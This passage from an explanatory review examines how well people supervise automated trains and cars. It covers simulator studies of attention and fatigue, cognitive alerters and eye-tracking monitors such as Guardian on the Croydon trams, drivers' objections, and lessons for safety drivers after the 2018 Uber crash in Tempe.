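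The thesis also records two collisions, one under cruise control and one under the autopilot, and none under manual driving. Marinakos left both out of the comparison of stopping distances, which makes automation look safer than it was. However, the difference was reported as significant on the basis of one-sided tests, which can detect only harm from automation. Two-sided tests would give probabilities of about 6% for the autopilot and 7% for cruise control, just above the usual 5% limit. The evidence for a delay is therefore moderate.

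Marinakos and colleagues think that participants saw the car as early under automation as when driving by hand, but needed time to check the train's speed before judging how hard to brake. Participants' poor knowledge of their speed under the autopilot supports this explanation, but it does not account for the cruise control result, since people using cruise control knew their speed best and still stopped closer to the car. One participant gave a simpler explanation, that they had to "jump from passively driving to actively driving" and grab the controls. People driving by hand may also have approached the crossings more slowly, and a train at 95 km/h needs about 10% less distance to stop than one at 100 km/h.

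These results are compatible with the nearly equal response times in the earlier experiment, where Lanzilotta and Sheridan timed students until they applied full ordinary or emergency braking. A supervisor could begin braking almost as promptly as a manual driver but then take longer to decide that the emergency brake was needed, and recording only the first response would miss that delay.

The simulator also had an alerter, and participants lost two dollars if it braked the train. If they hit a car, they lost at most one dollar and also missed the dollar they would have earned for avoiding it. Neither report compares responses to the alerter with missed failures or late braking, which could have directly tested whether people supervising an autopilot keep answering an alarm while they overlook something else.

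In a separate analysis for the thesis, Marinakos gave participants 800 metres to notice and correct a brake failure, which allows 19 seconds at 150 km/h but less than 10 at 300 km/h. They failed in three of eight cases at speeds up to 150 km/h and in six of ten at higher speeds. There were too few cases to establish a difference, but a delay that is harmless on a slow train could use up all the available time on a fast one.

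### Later braking for a failed signal

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, reached a less favourable conclusion about autopilots in an experiment they had presented at a conference in 2009. They trained 40 students to drive a simple computer simulation of an intercity passenger train, and divided them among four levels of automation:

- manual driving
- manual driving with signals displayed in the cab
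- manual driving with cab signals and automatic intervention against speeding
- an autopilot.

Each student faced a signal failure within the first 10 minutes and another after 60 minutes. The researchers measured how far the train was from the failed signal when the student began emergency braking. *Level of automation* (Spring, McIntosh and colleagues, 2008), a preliminary account, described the failure as a "low salience" event, meaning that it did not stand out. A student therefore had to be looking for it, whereas a car across the track is conspicuous.

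The students with the autopilot braked latest. Those with cab signals tended to do better than those with no aids, and adding the intervention against speeding brought performance back to about the manual level. Attention therefore did not worsen steadily as automation increased. A display that helped students anticipate the signals may have improved it, while taking away the controls made it worse.

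The study's abstract doesn't give the size of the autopilot's effect in metres or seconds, so the effect's practical importance is uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only ten students. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect. The experiment could therefore detect a serious deterioration under the autopilot but could easily have missed smaller differences between the other groups.

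The comparison between early and late failures is weaker evidence. Only the autopilot group tended to brake later when the failure came after an hour than when it came near the start, and Spring and colleagues call this a trend. Such a decline would be expected if supervising a train tires people faster than driving it. But the autopilot group may have been slower from the beginning, with the apparent decline due to chance. In that case, a fault in the first ten minutes would be nearly as dangerous as one after an hour, and limiting shift length would not solve the problem.

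*Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation* (Spring, McIntosh and Baysari, 2009) describes the researchers' plan to follow this up by giving people supervising an autopilot a vigilance device to respond to.

### Fatigue in professional drivers

Experiments with students can show how automation changes attention, but students have not spent years working early and night shifts. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, tested 26 train drivers in a two-hour simulator study with manual and automated driving. They took physiological measurements and asked the drivers how tired they felt. Fatigue increased significantly during the study.

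An increase over two hours does not show that automation caused it, because manual drivers also tire, especially on a monotonous simulated route. The relevant quantity is how much faster fatigue grows when the system is driving:

effect of automation = (rise in fatigue when automated) − (rise in fatigue when manual)

If drivers' sleepiness rose by three points on a scale under automation and by two under manual driving, automation would account for only one of the three points. The researchers expected automation to add to fatigue, but the overall increase alone doesn't show that it did.

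Later German research compared grades of automation more directly. In *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) studied 32 professional drivers, each working at a single grade. At the highest grades, they sat in a control centre, monitored trains remotely and drove them by hand when a disruption required it. Across a wider set of laboratory studies with professional drivers, intermediate automation combined with growing monotony led to more fatigue and poorer handling of failures. These results improved at higher grades, where the work was more varied.

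This suggests that the danger comes less from automation itself than from having too little to do. A remote operator who deals with problems on one train after another may stay more alert than a driver watching a single train run normally. Brandenburger and Naumann (2019), in *On Track*, therefore propose that people diagnose, drive and recover driverless main-line trains remotely. That would remove the cab driver's monotony, but the operator would have to take over a train without having watched the line it had just travelled.

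### Why the experiments reached different results

Much of the disagreement disappears if equipment failures are considered separately from events on the line. In both Volpe experiments, people supervising an autopilot noticed faults on the instrument panel about as well as people driving by hand. When they had to brake for something outside, those supervising stopped closer to it in the second Volpe experiment and braked later in the Australian one. Only Lanzilotta and Sheridan found no clear delay, and their result does not rule out a delay of several seconds.

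An autopilot that controls speed frees the driver's attention for other instruments. But controlling speed also keeps a driver's hands on the lever, gives a sense of how fast the train is moving, and provides a reason to look ahead. A supervisor loses these benefits and may not notice the loss until the train has to stop. Railways would therefore be mistaken to test supervisors only with faults on a screen. Automation could appear to improve attention in such a test even while it slows the most urgent response.

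The students' inexperience probably made the autopilot look more helpful than it would be for professionals. After a few hours of training, a student has to think constantly about speed limits and braking points, so handing over that work frees a lot of attention. An experienced driver does much of it with little effort and has less to gain. But professionals know the route better, which might help them notice that a train is in the wrong place or going too fast. None of the three student experiments can show which difference matters more.

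Trip length does not fully explain why the results differ. Lanzilotta and Sheridan used the longest shifts, at three hours, yet found no clear harm from the autopilot. They didn't compare early failures with late ones, so they could have missed a decline during the shift. Marinakos and colleagues' trips were long enough for a vigilance decrement but short compared with a working day, and participants rested for at least ten minutes between them. Brandenburger and colleagues followed professional drivers for longer and found that fatigue kept growing, which is a reason not to extrapolate from a 45-minute trip to an eight-hour shift.

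Events were unrealistically frequent in all the student experiments. Lanzilotta and Sheridan's participants met two emergencies an hour. At that rate, a driver who spent 1,500 hours a year at the controls would meet 3,000 a year. Marinakos told participants during training to expect about two equipment failures in a trip, so someone who had seen none after half an hour had good reason to look harder. Spring and colleagues left at least 50 minutes between their two events, which is more realistic, but a driver on a working railway may go for months without having to correct the system.

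People would probably supervise less well when events are rare, partly because they come to trust equipment that has always worked. Rare events might also make the difference between manual and automated driving larger than the experiments suggest. However rare emergencies are, a manual driver has to look at every signal and speed limit to do the job, while a supervisor can stop looking for a whole shift without any immediate consequence.

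In the Volpe failures, participants had to notice a faulty motor, bearing or brake, or a car that the system was never designed to see. None of the failures involved the autopilot itself, so participants never had to catch it accelerating towards a red signal while its displays looked normal. That task could be harder, because the supervisor would have to compare what the train was doing with what it should have been doing. On a grade 2 line, automatic train protection, which is separate from the autopilot, would normally stop the train, but a supervisor without such a backup would be the only check.

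### What Europe's railways expect

Dutch, Swedish and German railways are preparing to use more automatic driving on main lines. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), written for Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership, assesses the effects on staff. For Sweden's Iron Ore Line, it compares a driver's present tasks with those at grade 2 and predicts that drivers would do more monitoring and face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. The analysts based this prediction on a description of the work and earlier research, and did not measure drivers doing the new job.

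Dressler and colleagues also describe a simulator study by a Dutch train operator, which found limits to how well drivers could stay focused on the task while the system drove. As a result, railways might allow automatic driving only for set periods. The researchers say more work is needed to determine which parts of a journey should have such limits.

A time limit could keep drivers practised and interrupt long spells of watching. But each change of mode creates a handover, and a driver who had lost track of the mode might wait for the train to brake itself when it no longer would. Dressler and colleagues call this mode confusion and treat it as a separate risk. Manual driving may therefore be most useful on a section with plenty to do, such as the approach to a busy station, with the driver taking over well before it. A driver who took over only at the first caution signal would have to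 regain awareness of the train and respond to the signal at the same time.

Automated driving may also give controllers outside the cab more to do. The project's own simulation in the Netherlands had a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller work together on the line between Hoofddorp and Weesp. The controllers' workload increased because information from the automatic driving system did not fit well with their existing traffic software and procedures. Better integration of the systems might solve this problem. Until then, a railway shouldn't assume that a controller will have spare attention to notice a driver's lapse.

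Automation may eventually change the signaller's job in the same way as the driver's. Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, in *Automation in Railway Operations*, study a German scenario in which one system sets the routes and another drives the trains. If both systems normally work without help, the driver and the signaller could each be monitoring automation when one needs the other to notice a problem.

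### Lines in daily automatic operation

Some railways have used supervised automatic driving for decades. When the Volpe experiments began, Germany's high-speed ICE trains already relied heavily on automatic speed control, with the driver as a monitor, while French and Japanese high-speed railways left more control to people. Marinakos designed the second experiment's autopilot to follow both signals and speed limits, as the German one did. The Volpe reports use these railways as examples of design and give no measurements of their drivers' attentiveness.

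More of the evidence from daily service concerns metros. Dressler and colleagues cite incidents at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground in 2018 and on the Bucharest Metro in 2019, both in grade 2 operation. Drawing on an earlier safety analysis, they link such incidents to boredom and monotony. The errors they list include missed hazards, wrongly operated doors and late emergency responses, all in tasks that grade 2 leaves to the driver.

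The incidents confirm that supervisors miss things in real service, but not that they miss more than manual drivers, who also overlook passengers and open the wrong doors. A fair comparison would need errors per departure in each mode, preferably with the same drivers and platforms, and no such comparison appears to have been published. Without one, boredom is a plausible explanation for a particular error but hard to separate from a poor camera view, a crowded platform or an ordinary mistake.

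Metro experience may also give too favourable a picture of automatic driving on long main lines. The driver of a metro train that stops every two minutes manages 30 departures an hour. A freight driver may have nothing comparable to do for an hour or more, on a line with level crossings, animals and fallen trees that the automatic system cannot detect. On automatic freight trains, stretches like the Jumperkine driver's last six minutes before the red signal could become a normal part of the job.

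## Trials of other ways to monitor or hold attention

Since the NTSB asked for a cognitive alerter in 1999, researchers have tested alarms and questions that require some thought. Others have studied driver state monitoring, which uses cameras or sensors to estimate drowsiness or inattention from the driver's eyes, head or body.

### Alarms that require thought

Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*, compared a conventional alerter with one that set a simple mental task. Four university students each did vigilance tasks throughout a day session and a night session of four or eight hours, with a different alerter in each session. The researchers measured how much of the time the students' eyes were closed and how quickly they reacted.

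Students with the mental-task alerter closed their eyes less at night and reacted faster in the vigilance tasks by day. But each student worked only one night, so the night comparison is between different people. If two students used each alerter, chance would put the two most wakeful students in the mental-task group one time in six. The researchers planned two more phases.

Spring and colleagues planned a follow-up to their autopilot experiment in which people supervising a train would answer 60 prompts during a 70-minute journey. Some would press a button when they heard a tone. Others would answer a maths quiz about upcoming speed signs and signals by choosing one of nine numbered buttons. The researchers predicted that the prompts would improve vigilance, but their 2009 paper reports only the design of the experiment.

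In principle, the quiz would test attention much better than the tone, because a person pressing at random would be right only one time in nine. Suppose the hypothetical driver from earlier, who attends to the line 90% of the time, answers 95% of the questions correctly when attentive and guesses when inattentive. One correct answer would raise the probability that the driver was attending from 90% to 98.7%, whereas pressing a simple button would raise it only to 90.4%.

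The real gain would be smaller, because an inattentive driver could look up at the signal when asked about it. The answer would then reveal little about the driver's attention a moment earlier, but the driver would at least have read the signal. A larger difficulty is that the device needs data on what the signal shows to check the answer. A simulator can easily supply this, but on a railway, equipment with the same data could brake the train at a red signal whether or not the driver answered correctly.

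### Questions over the intercom

Britain's Transport Research Laboratory tried asking qualified train drivers questions while they drove a training simulator. For *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015) recruited ten men, nine of whom completed two drives on different days. Each drive lasted about two hours and covered 47 miles (76 km) without stops, at no more than 30 mph (48 km/h). On one of the drives, an experimenter asked a question over the intercom every mile, 45 in all. The questions were about the track, the instruments and possible emergencies, and drivers could skip them when busy.

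| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload score | 45.6 | 57.1 |
| Sleepiness by the end (1 = extremely alert, 9 = extremely sleepy) | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Drivers who described themselves as drowsy | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Track workers for whom drivers sounded the horn | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The questions made the drive feel more demanding and the drivers feel livelier, although the difference in sleepiness ratings was not statistically significant. The questions had no detectable effect on the driving. Drivers held their speed equally well on both days and, with or without questions, missed many of the places where the experimenters had silenced the AWS sound. All nine drivers noticed a level crossing with its barriers raised, which each met only once.

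The track workers were a weak test because drivers noticed 93% of them without any help. If the questions had raised the true rate to 99%, the experiment would have needed about 160 track workers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The silent AWS magnets left more room for improvement, but Robinson and colleagues suspect that some drivers were sensitive to them and others were not, regardless of condition. They also note that most of the drivers had never seen the route before, which may have kept them alert on both days.

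It is also unclear why the drivers felt less drowsy. To keep the drive monotonous, the researchers had them report faults with a button instead of speaking to a signaller. With the questions, drivers heard a person's voice every two minutes. They may have felt less drowsy because they had company, not because they had to think. If so, an automatic quiz might not have the same effect.

Most of the drivers said the questions had helped them, but they were clear that they would not want to be asked them in real service. Robinson and colleagues accepted this. They had chosen the questions to show that something could relieve low workload, and thought any practical version would have to adapt to the journey so that it did not distract a busy driver.

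### Measuring sleepiness from the eyes

A camera can monitor drivers without giving them anything extra to do. The most common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eye closure:

PERCLOS = time with the eyes closed ÷ length of the interval

A driver whose eyes are closed for six seconds in a minute scores 10% on PERCLOS. The score is the same for six one-second closures as for a single six-second closure, which is much more dangerous while it lasts. PERCLOS is therefore suited to tracking drowsiness over minutes, but a device meant to catch a microsleep must also time each closure.

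*System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) estimates that an eye monitor could detect a sleeping driver in two seconds, while a conventional British vigilance device could take 65 seconds to brake the train. These times come from a proposed design, not a trial. At 125 mph (201 km/h), a train travels about 110 metres in two seconds and 3.6 kilometres in 65 seconds.

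Monitoring eye closure also addresses only part of the problem. Mok cites RSSB figures in which attention and alertness were factors in 49% of SPADs, while the driver was asleep or incapacitated in only another 4%. To detect a driver who is awake but looking at a phone, a monitor has to estimate gaze direction, not just head position, because people often look at a phone without turning their heads. No camera can detect whether a driver looking straight at a yellow signal has registered it.

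### Requiring two detectors to agree

False alarms are a serious drawback of any monitor that a driver must use all day. Aboukhalil tried to reduce them by combining an infrared eyelid monitor with an ordinary alerter's record of whether the driver was using the controls. He measured drivers' head movements in real cabs, tested a prototype eyelid monitor on a bench, and used the results to build a computer simulation. In the simulation, sounding the alarm only when both detectors indicated drowsiness cut the rate of false alarms about tenfold, but raised the chance of missing a drowsy driver by a few percentage points.

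To see why, suppose that each detector gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods when a driver is alert and misses 3% of the periods when the driver is drowsy, and that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | False alarms | Drowsy periods missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 3% |
| Both detectors must agree | 10% × 10% = 1% | 1 − (97% × 97%) ≈ 6% |
| Either detector is enough | 1 − (90% × 90%) = 19% | 3% × 3% ≈ 0.1% |

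Aboukhalil found that the system might work even better if it required both detectors to agree above 25 mph (40 km/h) and accepted a warning from either one below that speed.

The errors of real detectors are unlikely to be independent. A driver who looks down to read an order may appear to have closed eyes while also not touching the controls, which would trigger both detectors. More seriously, an activity monitor would have registered the Macdona driver's habitual use of the throttle and horn as alertness, and a rule requiring both detectors to agree would then have suppressed a correct warning from the eyelid monitor. The accuracy of the simulated rate of missed alarms depends on its assumptions about how often drowsy drivers operate the controls out of habit. Aboukhalil thought the results justified building a prototype and testing it in a simulator with real drivers.

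### When the camera loses the driver

*Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an American test of whether eye-tracking equipment could follow train drivers. Nine passenger train drivers made a dull night-time run in a full-size simulator, travelling for about two hours in each direction at 80 mph (129 km/h). A fixed camera above the controls tracked each driver's face, and five drivers also wore glasses with small cameras pointing at their eyes.

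The camera usually located the driver's head, but in every session it spent more than half of the time tracking the pupils poorly, and it needed them to determine where the driver was looking. It lost drivers' faces when they leaned back, shifted in their seats or stood up. The longest loss lasted 267 seconds, in which a train at 80 mph travels nearly ten kilometres. Dunn and colleagues note that drivers are more likely to stand and move around when they are fighting off fatigue. The camera is therefore more likely to lose drivers when they are tired, which is when its measurements matter most.

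A long loss of tracking might mean that the driver has collapsed out of view, but the camera could not distinguish this from the driver standing up. A traditional vigilance device could help by requiring the driver to press a button whenever the camera loses sight of their face.

The glasses moved with the driver's head but slipped out of position. They once recorded a driver's eyes as closed for more than three minutes, but the video showed this was false. Another time, they failed to detect either pupil for almost five minutes. Data from three of the ten one-way trips were lost because of equipment problems, such as a frozen laptop. The glasses had to fit tightly, which the drivers found uncomfortable.

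The two devices probably interfered with each other as well. The camera recorded 232 periods of more than five seconds in which a driver seemed to be looking away from the track. The five drivers wearing glasses accounted for 213 of them, about 43 each, compared with about five each for the other four. The drivers with glasses are unlikely to have been nine times as inattentive. The infrared lights on the glasses may have confused the camera.

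The camera's eyelid tracking was much better for the four drivers without glasses, so a camera may detect long eye closures even where it can't measure gaze. Using several cameras would reduce tracking losses but cost more. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither device was ready for use in trains. They also placed eight obstructions on or near the track for the drivers to report, but did not analyse whether drivers missed more of them when the devices indicated fatigue or inattention.

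### Heart rate and other signs of fatigue

In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, the German researchers Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues tested a wider range of sensors on 14 professional drivers, who each supervised three fully automated drives in a simulator. The drivers only had to work the dead-man control and sound the horn for objects on the track. During the second drive, they also did a demanding memory task for 55 minutes, which was meant to tire them. The researchers then compared the third drive with the first.

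Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, was the only one of eight measures that changed significantly. It fell, although the researchers had said that fatigue should raise it. They nevertheless reported that every change was in the expected direction, so either the prediction or the result appears to be wrong. The measure needs to be confirmed before a railway relies on it.

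Drivers blinked for longer, missed more of the dead-man control's reminders and felt sleepier. These differences were large but could have been due to chance in such a small group. Even so, the missed reminders fit the slowing of responses before the Jumperkine collision. Reaction times to objects on the track, the study's nearest measure of attention to the line, did not change significantly. No group skipped the memory task, so its effects can't be separated from those of sitting in a simulator for longer.

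Heart sensors may be hard to use in a cab. Robinson and colleagues had their drivers wear chest straps meant for athletes, and recorded heart rates as high as 2,136 beats a minute. They suspected the electrodes had dried out because the drivers weren't sweating, and abandoned the data. Bosch and colleagues have since repeated their experiment with six drivers on a real railway.

### Guardian on the Croydon trams

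After the Sandilands accident, the Croydon tramway installed Guardian, a system made by the Australian company Seeing Machines, without waiting for such studies. Transport for London (TfL) had compared Guardian with a prototype that prompted the driver at regular intervals (TfL, 2017). TfL's specification called for regular prompts, but TfL preferred Guardian because the system monitored drivers constantly and alerted them only when necessary. Guardian also needed no connection to the tram's controls. It was already common in lorries, and tens of thousands of units were in use around the world, though none on a railway.

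*Introduction of a fleet wide vigilance system* (Forget, 2017) describes Guardian, which uses infrared sensors and cameras to track small movements of the driver's eyes, face and head. When Guardian detects fatigue or distraction, it sounds an alarm and vibrates the driver's seat. It also alerts the operator, Tram Operations Ltd, through a data centre in Arizona. The plan was to try Guardian on six trams for about two weeks before switching it on across the fleet.

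Guardian does not apply the brakes. Stewart (2020) gives the reasons in *RAIB Report*, a letter from the rail regulator to the accident investigators. Guardian lacked the safety rating that braking equipment requires, and its manufacturer advised against connecting it to the brakes. Tram drivers in busy streets also sometimes need to look away from the track ahead, and the operator judged that sudden braking each time would do more harm than good.

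The tramway instead added a separate system at 13 high-risk places. It brakes any tram that exceeds the speed limit by more than 10% or 5 km/h, whichever is greater, regardless of what the driver is doing. The driver at Sandilands may have been awake but confused, in which case his eyes might have looked normal to Guardian's camera. A speed check before the curve would have braked the tram either way.

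### What the falling counts measure

The published results from Croydon are impressive but hard to compare.

| Source | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Operator's figures to Croydon Council, early 2019 | Alerts down 47% since October 2017 |
| Operator's figures to the regulator (Stewart) | 382 fatigue events in 11 months, then 167 in 10 months |
| RSSB presentation, 2024 | Fatigue events down 75%, distraction events down 30% |
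| Manufacturer, 2026 | Fatigue events down 86% since 2017 |

The first row comes from minutes published by Croydon Council, which also record only 16 Guardian activations in 12 months. That is hard to reconcile with hundreds of fatigue events unless the operator was counting different things. The 75% and 30% figures come from Leach's *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices* (2024). Seeing Machines' *Croydon Tramlink* (2026) describes the last figure as a fall in "incidents", which might suggest accidents, but the company's web page, *Croydon Tramlink & Guardian*, calls them "events".

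All these counts of fatigue come from the device. They would fall if drivers became less sleepy, but also if the company adjusted the software or drivers learned to sit in ways that set off fewer alarms. The operator told the council that Guardian had improved drivers' posture, so the drivers had evidently changed how they sat. Nobody was measuring eye closures before October 2017, so there is no earlier count.

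Stewart's figures are the most informative because the operator used Guardian's data to redesign drivers' shifts between the two periods. Fatigue events then fell from about 35 a month to 17. The alarm was working in both periods, so it can't explain the difference. If the fall was real, the most likely cause is that drivers were less tired when they came to work. The operator also limited drivers to eight days of work in a row, and later to five. Seeing Machines adds that Guardian's data led to several drivers being diagnosed with illnesses, including sleep apnoea and diabetes.

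These benefits come from using Guardian to find out when and why drivers get tired. They don't depend on the alarm making a drowsy driver notice a hazard, and drivers can benefit before a shift begins.

### The drivers' objections

Drivers resisted Guardian at first. BBC News' *Croydon crash* reported in 2017 that the union ASLEF was balloting its members on industrial action. ASLEF officer Finn Brennan complained that the company had begun installing the system without consulting staff, and said there was no evidence that it would have prevented the accident at Sandilands. His point about the evidence was reasonable, given the doubt about the driver's state.

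The union also raised health concerns. According to the safety magazine SHP, about 20 drivers reported symptoms such as headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision, which they blamed on the infrared light. TfL replied that the device had been independently tested and certified as safe for indefinite use, and that it exposed drivers to less than 2% of the infrared light in normal sunlight. According to Rail Engineer, TfL responded to fears of surveillance by saying that Guardian did not film drivers constantly and saved only the three seconds before an alarm.

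ASLEF called a strike for 13 November 2017 but suspended it after talks. Under the terms reported in British Trams Online's *Tramlink strike suspended*, a professor of ophthalmology would carry out an independent review, the operator would switch Guardian off if it proved harmful, and drivers with symptoms could have an independent medical examination. By early 2019 the operator was telling the council that Public Health England had found the devices safe and that the unions now supported them. Seeing Machines acknowledges that installing the devices rapidly after the accident damaged drivers' acceptance, which the operator then had to rebuild.

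Guardian may not have caused the reported symptoms, since dry eyes and headaches are common in shift workers. But an operator that switches on a camera before answering such concerns may get worse data as well as a dispute, because drivers can cover the lens or turn away from it.

Dutch drivers have raised similar questions about trust. For *Eyes on the Tracks*, Rietveld (2024) held discussions with four drivers and four office staff at the Dutch national railway. The drivers distrusted individual measurements because managers might use them to judge performance or assign blame after an incident. They did not always see enough advantage over the dead-man pedal, which they already used to judge their own alertness. They also wanted to remain responsible for staying attentive. Rietveld therefore suggests that drivers may be more willing to accept a system that informs them about their alertness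 than one that sounds an alarm. Four drivers can't represent a workforce, but their worry about blame matters in practice because a device meant to reveal fatigue will reveal less if drivers expect to be punished for it.

### Main-line trials in Britain

Britain is now testing similar equipment on main-line trains. RSSB reviewed 61 devices and drew up 108 requirements before choosing a camera system that detects microsleeps and visual distraction. Leach describes a planned 12-month trial with three train companies. For one month the equipment would record drivers without alerting them, to provide the baseline that Croydon lacks.

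RMT's *Train Driver in Cab Attention & Alertness Monitoring Device* (2025), a letter to the union's drivers, names the companies in the trial as LNER, c2c and DB Cargo and says that false readings forced a temporary pause. By November 2025, RMT was reporting that some DB Cargo drivers would not cooperate and that LNER was struggling to position the equipment so that it worked properly. If the drivers who refuse differ from the rest, for example by being more tired, the results will not represent the whole workforce.

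RMT opposes the cameras because it fears that companies will rely on them instead of dealing with the causes of fatigue. The shift changes in Croydon show that an operator can address those causes, but having the cameras does not oblige it to. In February 2026, Leach said in *High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* that it was still "early days" and gave no results. He hoped that the data would show how start times, breaks, days off and health affect microsleeps.

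The trial is unlikely to show whether the cameras prevent SPADs. Britain has about 300 a year, so the few trains with cameras will have only a handful. The trial could show whether drivers open their eyes sooner when an alarm sounds than they did in the silent month.

### Evidence that drivers notice more hazards

Opening the eyes sooner helps only if the driver then sees what is on the line. Dattel and colleagues came closest to showing this benefit. Their students reacted faster by day, but the evidence is very weak because it comes from four students doing a laboratory task. Robinson and colleagues tested hazard detection directly and found no improvement.

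In Croydon, sudden braking that the operator attributed to driver error fell by 52% between April 2018 and January 2020. Stewart describes such braking as the greatest source of harm to passengers. Guardian may have helped, since drivers who are watching the road ahead should need to brake suddenly less often. But the tramway also introduced new shifts, training based on maps of where drivers tended to lose attention, and a device that warned drivers when they exceeded the speed limit. Any of these could have reduced sudden braking.

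The operator also told the council that collisions had fallen by 27%. According to the tramway's risk assessment, the expected number of collisions with vehicles and people is about 24 a year. A 27% fall would be six or seven fewer collisions a year, and two years with the same underlying risk typically differ by about that much.

There is no good evidence that any of the camera or sensor systems makes drivers notice more hazards. The case for Guardian's usefulness is the strongest, mainly because the operator acted on its data before drivers started work. The equipment in the American study could not yet provide reliable data, and Aboukhalil's combined detector exists only as a simulation.

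An operator could test the alarm by leaving the cameras on, switching the alarm off for randomly chosen shifts, and comparing sudden braking and missed signals between shifts with and without it. Few people would agree to an experiment that let a driver sleep. Switching off only the distraction alarm would be easier to defend, and would also test the harder claim that a camera can help a driver who is awake.

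## How far the railway evidence applies to safety drivers in automated cars

Most of the railway evidence comes from people who drove trains by hand, whereas safety drivers supervise an automated car. Applying the evidence to safety drivers means allowing for this change from driving to supervising, which the simulator studies examined, and for the differences between a railway and a city street.

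The best-documented failure by a safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and its safety driver did in the last seconds before the crash.

### The two jobs

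| | Train driver | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| What the person controls | Throttle and brakes, or very little between stations at grade 2 | Nothing until they take over, then steering, brakes and accelerator |
| How often they must act | At every change of speed, or rarely at grade 2 | Whenever the system errs; the Tempe operator had last taken over 19 minutes before the crash |
| Time to act | 91 seconds from the yellow signal to the red at Beresfield | 2 to 4 seconds at Tempe |
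| Route knowledge | Detailed knowledge of signals, gradients and curves | 73 automated runs of an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop at Tempe |
| Training | Long training on a particular line | At least three weeks at Uber |
| What brakes the vehicle if they fail | A vigilance device, and automatic train protection on some lines | Automatic emergency braking, if the developer leaves it on |

The most important difference is how long the driver has to act. The Uber car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph (71 km/h) at the braking rate police measured in Tempe, while the Beresfield coal train needed 579 metres from a slightly lower speed. A car's driver can therefore act on what is in view, but gets no yellow signal beforehand. A train driver who looks down for five seconds between signals has usually missed nothing important, but a safety driver may miss nearly the whole event in that time.

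Knowing the route also helps safety drivers less than train drivers, who can learn where every signal stands, because safety drivers can't learn in advance where someone will cross the street. After uneventful trips, they may even come to believe that looking away is safe. On her previous lap, the Tempe operator looked down without incident for 26.5 uninterrupted seconds on the road where she later hit the pedestrian.

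Interventions become rarer as the automation improves, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The robotaxi developer Motional reports in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) more than 2 million automated miles without an at-fault incident. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours, or more than 60 years' work for one person driving 1,500 hours a year. Safety drivers may have prevented some crashes by taking over, so they probably had to act more often than this figure suggests. Even so, a safety driver could now work for years without seeing the system cause a crash, much as most train drivers never see a collision.

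Braking is a less dependable response to a missed vigilance check in a car than in a train. Signals protect a stopped train from the one behind, but a car that brakes unexpectedly relies on the driver behind to notice. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed sudden braking, but a developer that copied the railway's penalty brake would add unexpected stops to a fleet that other drivers already hit from behind.

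### Matching the devices

A sensor that checks for hands on the steering wheel resembles a dead-man control, a prompt that the driver must answer at intervals resembles a vigilance device, and a cabin camera is a form of driver state monitoring. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, lists wheel sensors and eye, head and body tracking among the measures researchers have recommended for ordinary drivers.

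A wheel sensor has the same main weakness as a dead-man control. A person can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, just as the weight of a heavy driver's legs could hold down the pedal in the Waterfall tests. The sensor would also have worked poorly under Uber's procedures, which required operators to hover their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. It would have had no touch to detect, and any real steering switched the automation off. The hovering rule served the same purpose as a dead-man control, but Uber had no device to enforce it. The cars had cabin cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

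In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), researchers tried a more demanding kind of prompt on a test track. People sat in an automated car for seven monotonous three-minute laps. On the sixth, a voice agent began a two-minute conversation that asked them to observe and comment on the road and its surroundings. Like the intercom questions in the British train simulator, this makes people look outside, which a button does not. But the participants were allowed to do some other activities, and a separate safety driver supervised the car. A single conversation also can't show whether people would still look up properly after months of such conversations.

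### What employers use

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. The Croydon trams have a similar arrangement, and both let the employer act on a pattern of inattention before it causes an accident. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

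Waymo, Google's sister company, published a broader plan for its test drivers in 2022. *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, proposed ways to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) lists its five practical parts: education, awareness and reporting, "real-time vigilance assessment", "supplemental engagement" and adaptive scheduling. Judging by their names, vigilance assessment and supplemental engagement are the nearest equivalents of a vigilance device. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Favaro said that cameras can help but that technology alone is not the solution, as the Croydon results also suggest.

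More recent documents describe operators' duty to watch in more detail than how companies check that they are watching. Motional runs a supervised passenger service in Las Vegas. Its operators can take over with the wheel, the pedals or a button on the wheel, and a red emergency button stops the car. They receive classroom teaching, mentoring in the car and continuing education. Motional's descriptions of road testing and operator training don't mention a device that checks whether the operator is watching, though the company may use one.

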